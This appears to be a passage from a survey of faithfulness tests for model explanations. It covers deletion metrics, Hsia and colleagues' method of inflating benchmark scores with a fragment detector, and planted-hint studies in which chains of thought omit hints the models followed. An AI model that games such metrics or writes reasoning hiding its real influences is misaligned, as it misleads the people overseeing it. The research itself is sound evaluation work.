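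ε = the smallest size of δ for which f(*e*(*x*) + δ) ≠ *y*

Here *e*(*x*) is the embeddings of the text, *y* is the original answer, and δ may alter only the words that the explanation ranks highest. Yin and colleagues count a smaller ε as better because they expect a model to be most sensitive to changes in the words it relies on. Since ε can't be calculated exactly, they estimate it with an adversarial attack, a search for the change that does the most harm.

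The test assumes that changes of the same size are comparable across words, but embeddings aren't evenly spaced. In a dense region, a change of size 1 might carry a word past several others with different meanings, while in a sparse region the nearest other word might be at a distance of 3. A word could then have a low ε because it has close neighbors rather than because the model relies on it. The altered embeddings also usually don't correspond to any word, so the inputs are still unfamiliar, though less so.

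Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, do damage in proportion to importance. If an attribution gives a word the score *a*, between 0 and 1, each number in the word's embedding survives with probability

- *a*, when they measure sufficiency
- 1 − *a*, when they measure comprehensiveness

and otherwise becomes zero. A word with a score of 0.3 keeps about 30% of its numbers in the first case and 70% in the second. This uses the whole attribution, so nobody has to decide how many words to put in the rationale.

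To compare these soft measures with the original hard ones, Zhao and Aletras paired real attributions with random scores and calculated how often each measure rated the real one as more faithful, a proportion called diagnosticity. Softening raised diagnosticity overall, from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. But it lowered diagnosticity for sufficiency on news articles, from 0.385 to 0.294, and for comprehensiveness on reading comprehension, from 0.434 to 0.406. Chance would give 0.5, so even the better soft measure is only slightly above chance.

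The soft measures also assume that the sizes of the scores are meaningful, not just their order. An attribution that gives every word a score of 1 leaves the text intact when we measure sufficiency and erases it completely when we measure comprehensiveness, so it gets a perfect result on both even though it doesn't distinguish between words. The hard measures avoid this by fixing the length of the rationale, and the soft ones would need a similar limit on the sum of the scores.

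One of Zhao and Aletras's own examples seems to have a similar problem. For a news article in which integrated gradients spread importance almost evenly, the hard measures barely distinguished the attribution from random scores, but the soft ones gave it 0.997 for comprehensiveness and 0.962 for sufficiency. They present this as an advantage of the soft measures. It may be one if the model really weighed all the words equally, but uniformly high importance scores would have done as well on the soft measures for any other model.

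### One explanation method as the judge of the others

All these repairs change how the test deletes part of the input. Ju and colleagues object to scoring explanations by the resulting change in the model's output. One of the simplest explanation methods, leave-one-out, scores each word by how much the model's output falls when we delete that word alone. For our film review, it gives 0.4 to "moving" and zero to both "great" and "wonderful". A test that deletes the top-ranked word and measures the fall does the same calculation, so the explanations that score best are always those that agree with leave-one-out about the top word. The test is therefore wrong wherever leave-one-out is wrong, and if leave-one-out is never wrong, we don't need the other methods, except perhaps to save time.

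The objection also applies to deleting several words at once. For any fixed length, some rationale has the highest comprehensiveness, and for a short text we can find it by trying every combination of words. That search is itself an explanation method, and comprehensiveness measures how close other methods come to it. Hase and colleagues accept this conclusion. They developed a search for the rationales with the best scores, and it beat LIME, a popular explanation method, by up to 20.8 points on comprehensiveness.

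The results of these tests fit the objection too. DeYoung and colleagues compared three methods on seven datasets, and LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the outputs, had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On Yin and colleagues' test, which attacks the embeddings, the best-scoring method was one of their own that also attacks them. These methods might be more faithful than their rivals, or they might score higher only because they resemble the test more closely.

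A good result is more convincing when the explanation method works differently from the test. Samek and colleagues use this argument to defend layer-wise relevance propagation, which did best in their test. The method passes the output score back through the network and never alters the image. The circularity is also harmless if we only want to know what happens when words are missing, because deleting them is the right way to find out. It becomes a problem when we present the result as evidence of how the model handled the complete text.

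Ju and colleagues warn that an unreliable metric can spread through a field, because researchers who propose new methods have to report the same metrics as everyone else, and belief in those metrics encourages more methods designed to do well on them. They suspect that nobody will find a strictly accurate metric for attributions, which they call a "unicorn".

### Better scores for the same explanations

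Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can raise the scores enormously without improving any explanation. Their method relies on the fact that fragments are easy to recognize. They train a detector to tell whether an input is a complete text, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale missing, and put it in front of the model:

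1. If the text is complete, the original model answers as usual.
2. If the input is a rationale for some answer, the system reports 100% confidence in that answer.
3. If the rationale is missing, the system reports 0% confidence in that answer.

We could do this to the film program. Suppose its explanation is the word "cast", which the program never looks for. We add a rule that returns 1.0 for "cast" alone and 0 for our review without "cast". The program still gives the complete review 1.0 for the same reasons as before, but the false rationale now has a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and a perfect comprehensiveness score of 1.0.

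On real film reviews, Hsia and colleagues raised the comprehensiveness score of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's performance on complete reviews stayed at 92.4. The score for integrated gradients on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.03 to 0.73. Even random highlighting rose from 0.01 to 0.65 on the film reviews, well above LIME's original score of 0.38, the best among the ordinary methods.

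The altered system is a new model, and the scores correctly describe how it treats fragments, so the attack doesn't discredit a comparison of several explanation methods on one model that nobody has tampered with. But people want to explain the model's answers to complete texts, and those answers and their explanations hadn't changed. A high score therefore can't prove that an explanation is faithful, and it is especially weak evidence when the company reporting it also built the model.

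Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test that Jethani and colleagues designed to catch a different kind of cheating. In a two-part model like the one that Ju and colleagues built, the part that selects the rationale can predict the answer and encode it in its selection, for example by selecting a period for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X gives the rationale to a separate model that was trained on texts with random words missing and hasn't learned this code. If this model does much worse than the original system, the rationale is suspect.

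But a code made of ordinary words passes. Hsia and colleagues selected the words in each review that were most typical of reviews with the label the original model had predicted, without looking at how the model had reached that prediction. With ten words, the separate model was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original, which was close enough to pass under the 10% margin they used. With 100 words, it was right 92.4% of the time.

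They still think a better measure may be possible. They point to privacy research, where many formal definitions failed before researchers settled on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the results of an analysis can reveal about any one person.

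## How have tests of written reasoning been repaired?

Researchers can test a rationale by deleting the input words it picks out. Written reasoning may contain words that aren't in the input, so researchers need other ways to compare what a model writes with what it does. Most tests change the question or the written reasoning and look for a matching change elsewhere. As with deletion tests, critics found false verdicts, and later versions of the tests corrected them.

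### Inserted words

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained an editor model to insert words that change another model's answer. In one task, the model being tested reads two sentences, decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explains its answer. In one example, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neither". When the editor inserted "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the model answered "contradiction" and explained, "A man is not a tall person." The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

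For one version of the model, inserting random adjectives and adverbs exposed unfaithful explanations for 23% of the sentence pairs. The editor exposed them for 26%, and the two methods together for 35%. The model was the same each time, so the measured rate depends on how thoroughly the testers search as well as on the explanations.

Atanasova and colleagues' other test turns an explanation into a new question. One model answered that "The people are having a chat before going into the work building" didn't follow from a description of people talking outside a building. It explained that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. But when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second did follow, so its stated reason didn't lead to its original answer. This test needs explanations with a predictable form, and the researchers could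 rebuild fewer than half of the sentence pairs.

A model can pass the inserted-word test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* points out this loophole and a second defect. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as important because the answer changes, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't count. The paper therefore measures impact by the shift in probabilities:

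impact = ½ × the sum of |probability before − probability after| over all the possible answers

With two possible answers, the impacts are 0.02 and 0.48. The new score is the correlation between an insertion's impact and whether the explanation mentions it. Repeating the input no longer helps, because a model scores well only if its explanations mention important words more often than unimportant ones.

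The repaired test rated some explanations differently. Llama 2 70B's explanations failed the old test 24% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and 29% of the time for sentence pairs. On the repaired test, the correlation was only 0.08 for the commonsense questions, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. The explanations for the commonsense questions tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

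Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) continued this work with 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They replaced the probabilities with a record of whether the answer changed, and the resulting scores accounted for 92% of the variance in the original scores. The probabilities therefore mattered less than the earlier paper's title suggests. Most of the improvement seems to have come from penalizing unnecessary mentions.

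They also found that the correlation depends on how often insertions change the answer. Let *h* be the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention, *f* the share of other insertions they mention, and *k* the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Then

correlation = √*k* (*h* − *f*) / √[(*hk* + *f*)((1 − *h*)*k* + 1 − *f*)].

Suppose a model can write detailed or brief explanations with these rates:

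| Explanations | *h* | *f* | Correlation if 50% of insertions change the answer | Correlation if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Brief | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The detailed explanations rank above the brief ones when answers change often, but below them when changes are rare. The mention rates are invented, but 1.4% is the real figure for one large model on one of the datasets. Testers choose which words to insert, so they can reverse a ranking without learning anything new about the explanations.

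Siegel and colleagues repair the test by asking the same model for explanations of several lengths, plotting *h* against *f* for each length, and measuring the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about impact and 1 if they predict it perfectly. Together, the two kinds of explanation in the table give an area of 0.83, no matter how rarely the answer changes.

The original test's score is also inflated if few answers change and testers divide by all the examples. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies inserted-change tests to models that process images as well as text, and counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the reason. If 2% of the answers change and the explanations never mention why, the score is still 98%. The paper therefore also reports how often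 explanations mention the reason when the answer changes.

All of these versions treat any mention of a word as crediting it with influence on the answer. "I ignored the word 'great'" would therefore pass even if "great" had decided the answer. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on their scores could learn to list adjectives and adverbs, the only kinds of word they insert. They also expect little conflict between faithful and plausible explanations on commonsense tasks, so good scores there may be little evidence that a model would be faithful when it had an incentive to hide its reasoning.

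### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues' test checks whether a chain of thought mentions a suggested answer that the model followed. Chen and colleagues later applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models with three kinds of hint: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, a metadata tag that gave the answer, and a pattern of black squares that marked it. At least 80% of the chains failed for every hint, model and dataset, and nearly all failed when the hint was the tag or the squares.

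Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognize a hint, and that we can't then expect the model to report it. This is a good reason not to conclude that the model is concealing anything, but it doesn't make the explanation accurate. If a hint made of black squares changed the answer and the chain of thought gives only other reasons, the explanation is misleading whether or not the model could have written a better one.

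Zaman and Srivastava's own objection is that the chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation involves many influences at once, and a few sentences can't list them all. They reason that if the model is only leaving things out, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. They therefore generated 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint:

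faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With the professor hint, one model scored close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With the tag and the squares, sampling more chains hardly raised the score.

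The rise to 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its chains would reach 0.89 after sixteen attempts. A user also normally reads only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava accept that, for a single question, the measure can't distinguish a model that always uses the hint and sometimes says so from one that is only occasionally faithful. They argue that the differences between hints favor the first interpretation, since random faithfulness should produce similar growth for every hint. But a model could mention hints at random and still be much more likely to mention a professor than a metadata tag.

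Their other argument separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. The model might respond to the hint directly, or the hint might change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure each effect, they combine questions and chains that didn't originally go together:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, old chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, new chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old chain)

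The model wrote the old chain without the hint and the new chain with it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the old chain and no hint. If adding the hint while keeping the old chain raises this to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If using the new chain without the hint raises it from 10% to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that these chains aren't purely post-hoc. That is convincing, but in the terms of *The Probabilities Also Matter*, it is evidence that the answer depends on the chain, not that the chain describes the decision accurately. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write a bad argument for the same answer and then follow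 it. The argument would contribute to the answer without revealing the professor's influence.

The test also requires deciding whether a chain mentions the hint, and researchers usually have another language model do this. Zaman and Srivastava's judge matched their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite these errors because most chains contain no mention. Zaman and Srivastava's comparisons with other tests led to the same conclusions when they kept only chains without any of the hint's words.

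Newer experiments separate how often a model follows a hint from how often it says so. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) uses the product

failure rate = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose chains state it).

When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned at greater length, the share of chains that stated one kind of cue rose from 15% to 82%, but the model followed the cue about as often as before. If it had followed the cue in half of its answers, the failure rate, meaning the share of answers that followed the cue without the chain stating it, would have fallen from 42.5% to 9% even though the model was no harder to sway. Longer chains also give the judge more text where it might find a mention of the cue. Some other models stated cues about as often at every effort setting.

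A test's result can also depend on whether the tester reads the model's reasoning or the answer shown to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in open-weight models that were given hints. They differed in how they treated the hint in 63% of cases with unethical hints and 39% of cases with hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Models with longer reasoning were about as likely to show this difference as models with shorter reasoning.

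### Damaged reasoning

If a model uses its written reasoning, then damaging the reasoning should affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed chains in four ways:

- They cut the chain short and asked for the answer immediately.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the chain.
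- They replaced the whole chain with dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and then chose 4.67%. It was evidently using what it had written.

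The chain of thought changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Replacing the chain with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model wasn't benefiting merely from extra time to compute. Rewording the chain didn't reduce accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words.

The low figures for science questions are hard to interpret. On the easiest set, the model was right 96% of the time with or without a chain of thought. A person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a correct derivation without needing it, and wouldn't change the answer if someone crossed out a line. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful, but they treat it as a warning sign because it has more ways to be wrong. They also say they can't tell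 how much weight each of their experiments deserves without ground truth.

This ambiguity affects their best-known result. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after writing a chain of thought than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues interpret this as less faithful reasoning in the larger model, but the larger model may have needed the chain less. Siegel and colleagues found the opposite trend in tests with inserted words, with larger models scoring better.

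#### Unlearning a step

Damaging a chain doesn't remove what the model knows. If we delete "whales are mammals" from its reasoning, the model can still use that fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the knowledge from the model itself:

1. The model writes a chain, and the researchers split it into sentences.
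2. For one sentence at a time, they adjust some of the model's weights to make the sentence's main words less probable.
3. They ask the adjusted model the original question without letting it write a chain.
4. If the answer has changed, they count the sentence as faithful. A chain passes if any of its sentences does.

The adjusted models were also checked for unintended damage. On average, they gave the same answers as before to at least 94.8% of the other questions tested, and their scores on a broad knowledge exam fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

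For one model on difficult science questions, unlearning changed the answer in 40% of cases, compared with 16% for inserted mistakes. Unlearning also found more faithful chains in most of the other comparisons, but for another model, on questions that require several facts, it changed the answer in 22% of cases, compared with 50% for inserted mistakes.

Tutek and colleagues treat an answer that changes after unlearning as strong evidence of faithfulness. They treat an unchanged answer as inconclusive, because the unlearning might have failed, the model might have had a second way to reach the answer, or the chain might have been unfaithful. They therefore call their result a lower bound on faithfulness.

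The share of answers that change after unlearning is a lower bound on faithfulness only if the unlearning is precise. Suppose a model classifies a whale as a mammal because it has lungs, but writes that whales produce milk. Unlearning the sentence about milk might damage related knowledge about whales and change the answer, even though the model hadn't relied on milk. Testing the model on unrelated questions wouldn't reveal this damage. Tutek and colleagues found that stronger unlearning changed answers more often, with a correlation of 0.935, and take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning could also produce this pattern by causing wider damage.

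The repair also limits which questions we can test. Tutek and colleagues use only questions to which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, because otherwise it may have reasoned differently in the two cases. This excludes problems that the model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, where Lanham and colleagues' tests are easiest to interpret.

#### Blocking the path

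Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the text and the weights alone and control which parts of the text the model can use when it answers. They argue that information should flow from the question to the chain and from the chain to the answer, with no shortcut. A faithful chain should therefore meet three conditions:

- It is sufficient, meaning that another model can work out the answer from the chain alone.
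- It is complete, meaning that the question adds nothing about the answer once we have the chain.
- It is necessary, meaning that changing the chain would change the answer.

One measure of necessity, KL-Nec, blocks the model's access to the chain and calculates how far its answer probabilities move:

KL-Nec = the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the possible answers

Here *p* is an answer's probability with the chain and *q* is its probability without the chain. If the model assigns two answers probabilities of 90% and 10% with the chain and 50% each without it, KL-Nec is 0.37. If blocking the chain makes no difference, KL-Nec is zero. A similar measure, which involves blocking access to the question, is used to look for shortcuts.

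Jia and colleagues prefer a gradient-based measure, which calculates how sensitive the answer is to a slight change in each piece of text. They measure necessity as the chain's share of the total sensitivity. This avoids removing any text, but a feature's gradient can be zero even when that feature was responsible for the result. The measure also adds up the sensitivity of every piece of the chain, so a chain might score higher just by being longer.

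### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, requires no changes to the text of the question and works for both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. It checks whether the same input words contribute to the answer and to the explanation. They estimate each word's Shapley value φ for the answer and divide it by the total size of all the values:

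*rⱼ* = φ*ⱼ* / the sum of |φ*ᵢ*| over all the input words

They do the same for every word of the explanation and average the results. This gives two lists of contributions, *a* for the answer and *e* for the explanation, and CC-SHAP is their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = Σ*aⱼeⱼ* / (√Σ*aⱼ*² × √Σ*eⱼ*²)

CC-SHAP is 1 if the contributions have the same proportions and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Suppose "great", "wonderful" and "moving" contribute 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to the score a language model gives our film review. If they contribute 0.6, 0 and 0.4 to the model's explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.81.

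Real scores were much lower. On the sentence-pair task, the averages for eleven models ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. Since nobody knows what a faithful explanation would score, we can't tell whether 0.18 is bad. Computing the measure also takes about four minutes per example, even though it only estimates the Shapley values from a small sample of word combinations.

Parcalabescu and Frank consider an explanation faithful only if input words contribute to it and to the answer in similar ways, but a true explanation can depend on words that didn't affect the answer. Suppose a model ignores a plot summary and correctly explains, "I ignored the summary of the heist and based the score on the word 'moving'." The word "heist" contributes to the explanation but not to the score, which lowers CC-SHAP.

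*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) still compares the answer with the explanation, but uses activation patching instead of Shapley values. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of the model into another, which brings the measure closer to the model's internal computation.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, go further and compare internal features instead of input words. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's activity into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. They run the model once on the question alone and once on the question with its chain, and find the features that are active in both runs when the model answers. They then remove these shared features from the first run and measure the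 drop in the answer's probability:

Δ*p* = probability of the answer − probability after removing the shared features

A large drop shows that the answer depended on features that are also active after the model reads its chain. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The experiment also revealed a weakness in measures that only compare two lists, as CC-SHAP does. Features can be active in both runs but have little effect on the answer. When the two runs had above-average similarity, the chance of an above-average Δ*p* rose only from 50% to 54%.

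A large Δ*p* still doesn't show that the sentences in the chain are true. A good argument about whales and a bad one could both activate features for whales. Wang and colleagues rule out the possibility that the shared features merely identify the answer, but they also find important shared features that the chains never express. Like Tutek and colleagues, they use only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain.

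Testers also have to choose where in the network to measure. In one model, Δ*p* differed by as much as 0.3 between neighboring layers. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value or the average, but that choice could change which of two models scores higher.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

We can also ask whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do. This property is called simulatability. The other person or program, called the simulator, tries to guess the model's answer with and without the explanation:

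gain = accuracy with the question and explanation − accuracy with the question alone

The obvious problem is leakage. A simulator can predict the answer perfectly from "The answer is B because B is the best option," even though this explanation gives no real reason.

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) separates explanations that reveal the answer from those that don't, calculates how much each group improves a simulator's accuracy, and averages the two gains. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and the simulator is right 60% of the time without an explanation, 100% of the time with a leaking one, and 55% of the time with one that doesn't leak. The overall gain is 0.31, but LAS is only (0.40 − 0.05)/2 = 0.175. Leaking explanations still get half the weight. Another measure, REV, compares the explanation with one that merely combines the question and the answer, and counts only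 the additional information that supports the answer. That information may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Counterfactual versions avoid the problem more directly by having the simulator answer a different question. Suppose the film program's explanation for a score of 0.4 is that it adds 0.4 for "moving". We can't tell from that score what the new score would be if "great" were added to the review, but we could from a fuller explanation of the rule. Jia and colleagues describe a training method that rewards chains for helping a simulator predict the model's behavior on changed inputs.

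These versions still depend on assumptions about the simulator and the choice of new questions. A strong simulator may guess the model's answers without the explanation, while a weak one may misunderstand an accurate explanation. Good predictions don't show how the model reached its answer, since the two versions of the film program are equally predictable. Zaman and Srivastava add that a chain can help a simulator predict the answer and still omit a planted hint.

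### Checking one repair against another

To test their measures of information flow, Jia and colleagues needed two models whose faithfulness they already knew. They gave two reasoning models difficult science questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, four language models judged whether the reasoning chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The chains did so 89.4% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so Jia and colleagues counted Qwen as more faithful.

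The gradient measures and Jia and colleagues' measure of sufficiency matched this ranking. KL-Nec ranked the models in the opposite order, and the researchers concluded that it was unreliable by itself. But with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

A low KL-Nec score may not be a mistake either. The hint contains the answer, so a model can follow it and openly say so without needing its chain. Blocking the chain would then change little, and KL-Nec would be low even though the chain was accurate. That low score is an error if a faithful chain only has to describe the answer's source accurately, but not if the chain has to produce the answer.

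Jia and colleagues had to use hint mentions because they had no independent record of either model's reasoning. The other repairs also lack such a record. Each removes a known false verdict by adding an assumption, such as that an explanation credits a word by mentioning it, that unlearning removes only the intended knowledge, or that a feature corresponds to a concept. Researchers can test parts of these assumptions, as Tutek and colleagues did with unrelated questions, but they can't check the new verdicts without ground truth.

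## How far do the tests disagree about the same explanations?

The same explanation often scores well on one test and poorly on another, so whoever chooses the test partly decides the result.

Shanklin and colleagues define a strict form of disagreement called "rank non-equivalence". Two tests are rank non-equivalent if, for some output of some model, one test scores explanation A above explanation B and the other scores B above A. The film program described earlier is an example, because "great" scored higher than "moving" on sufficiency but lower on comprehensiveness.

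Their own example also includes infidelity, a measure for attributions:

infidelity = average over the features of (attribution − drop in output when that feature is switched off)²

The example model has four features and outputs 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use the two features with the highest attributions as the rationale.

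| Attributions of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on a different measure, so any two measures rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. The model is not pathological either, since switching a feature on never lowers its output.

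The example proves that reversals are possible, but not that they are common. To find out how common they are, researchers have to run several tests on the same models and data. The results can differ because of random noise from run to run, because the tests examined different explanations (such as a post-hoc explanation and a chain of thought), or because the tests measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that two explanation methods should disagree if they compute different quantities, whereas a single method is unstable if its ranking changes from run to run.

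### Attributions

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which four methods explained why a model rated "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. LIME came last on sufficiency but first on a decision-flip test, which counts how many of the top-ranked words we must delete before the model's answer changes. Leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, came first on sufficiency and last on the decision-flip test.

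Chan and colleagues then measured the diagnosticity of six tests, meaning how often each favored a real attribution over random scores. For the language model BERT, comprehensiveness favored the real attribution in 76.7% of pairs and sufficiency in 73.6%. A test that only checks whether deleting the top word changes the answer favored it in 8.1%. That gap is mostly due to ties, because deleting one word rarely changes the answer, and when the answer stays the same, both attributions score zero. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have similar rates, but they could still disagree on anywhere from 3% to 50% of the pairs.

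Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, looked at individual heat maps. They trained a network to classify small photographs and explained its answers with four methods, plus an edge detector that ignores the network. They scored the maps with deletion curves and with a test that changes one pixel at a time. To see whether a test ranks the methods the same way for every photograph, they borrowed a statistic from psychological testing:

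α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 0.2 means that the rankings for different photographs disagree 80% as much as random rankings would, so the ranking for the next photograph is hard to predict. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the tests can be unreliable for individual maps and that they weren't measuring the same notion of faithfulness. They studied only one network, but they scored the same maps with every test, so differences between explanations can't be the cause of the tests' disagreement.

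Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three tests on five tabular datasets, such as credit records. They applied the tests to three explanation methods, each with four baselines, and to random scores as a control. One test adds noise to the most important features and measures how much the output changes. Another alters the features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance. The third compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the others, without altering the input, and favors the most typical set.

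Barr and colleagues report "little consensus", although the two tests that alter features ranked the same three combinations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. The third test chose only four of those fifteen winners. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, this test includes no standard for a good explanation and would probably choose a bad one if most of the candidates were bad. Much of the disagreement about the best explanations therefore comes from the test with the weakest claim to measure faithfulness.

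The noise test also gave conflicting results under different settings. In one experiment on spam emails, one baseline did best when up to 11 features were disturbed, another when 12 to 41 were, and a third when more than 41 were. With one kind of noise, random scores did better than one of the real explanations.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that tests with similar mechanisms tend to rank image explanation methods similarly. How much the tests in a study agree therefore depends on which ones are chosen. Agreement among three variants of a deletion test, for example, could look like a consensus.

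#### Networks that process graphs

An explanation of a graph network's prediction is usually part of the input graph, such as some of the bonds in a molecule. One common test changes the rest of the graph and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that, for some models and graphs, the same explanation can score at one end of the scale under one set of changes and at the other end under another.

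Their experiment on real rankings is weaker evidence. When they replaced the rest of the graph with part of another graph, a system called LECI scored 81 and one called GSAT scored 78. When they only deleted random connections, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. The change in order could be noise, because the scores varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs.

Another pair of tests disagreed by far more than that. Both delete connections from the explanation itself and measure how much the prediction changes, with a larger change scoring better. Azzolin and colleagues applied them to short explanations containing the top 30% of connections and to padded ones containing the top 90%. The existing test gave the short explanations 18 and the padded ones 21, while their new test gave the short ones 54 and the padded ones 34.

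The existing test deletes each connection with the same probability, so an important connection is equally likely to disappear however many useless ones surround it. The new test deletes a fixed number of connections. If it deletes one, a given important connection disappears half the time from an explanation with two connections, but only 5% of the time from one with twenty. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the existing test can't detect when an explanation is padded with useless connections. Anyone who wants explanations to leave out irrelevant parts therefore has a good reason to trust the new test more.

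### Written explanations

Parcalabescu and Frank compared eight existing tests and their own measure, CC-SHAP, on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples for each task. These are some of the pass rates on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

| Test | Kind of explanation | LLaMA 2-7b | Falcon-7b | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words into the input | Post-hoc | 65% | 12% | 58% |
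| Suggest an answer | Chain of thought | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Cut the chain short | Chain of thought | 53% | 1% | 0% |
| Replace the chain with dots | Chain of thought | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Add a mistake to the chain | Chain of thought | 58% | 5% | 0% |
| Reword the chain | Chain of thought | 47% | 99% | 100% |

Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the scores for LLaMA 2-7b run from 1% to 65%. That range mixes two kinds of explanation, because the 65% is for post-hoc explanations and the other scores are for chains of thought. The scores for chains of thought alone run from 1% to 58%, and most of that range comes from the suggested-answer test. Without that test, the scores run from 47% to 58%, and with only 100 examples each has a margin of error of about ten points.

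GPT-2 gets extreme scores because almost nothing the testers do to its chain of thought changes its answer. It gets 0% on the three tests that count a chain as faithful if damaging it changes the answer, and 100% on the rewording test, where the answer is supposed to stay the same. It also gets 100% on the suggested-answer test because the suggestion doesn't affect its answer. These scores are consistent as measurements of how GPT-2 reacts to changes in its chain, and contradict one another only if we read them as measurements of faithfulness.

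The other models seem to behave similarly. A model that used the content of its chain could score well on both tests, because cutting the chain short would often change its answer and rewording it wouldn't. But for ten of the 11 models on this task, the two scores add up to between 89% and 105%, so most of the models changed their answers about as often after a harmless rewording as after losing part of the chain. A model that does better on one test will therefore nearly always do worse on the other.

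Noise may cause some of the disagreement. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran each test three times on another task, the existing tests gave quite different results across runs, because the models wrote new explanations each time. CC-SHAP's results barely changed. If a model's answers varied at random, they would change equally often after either kind of damage.

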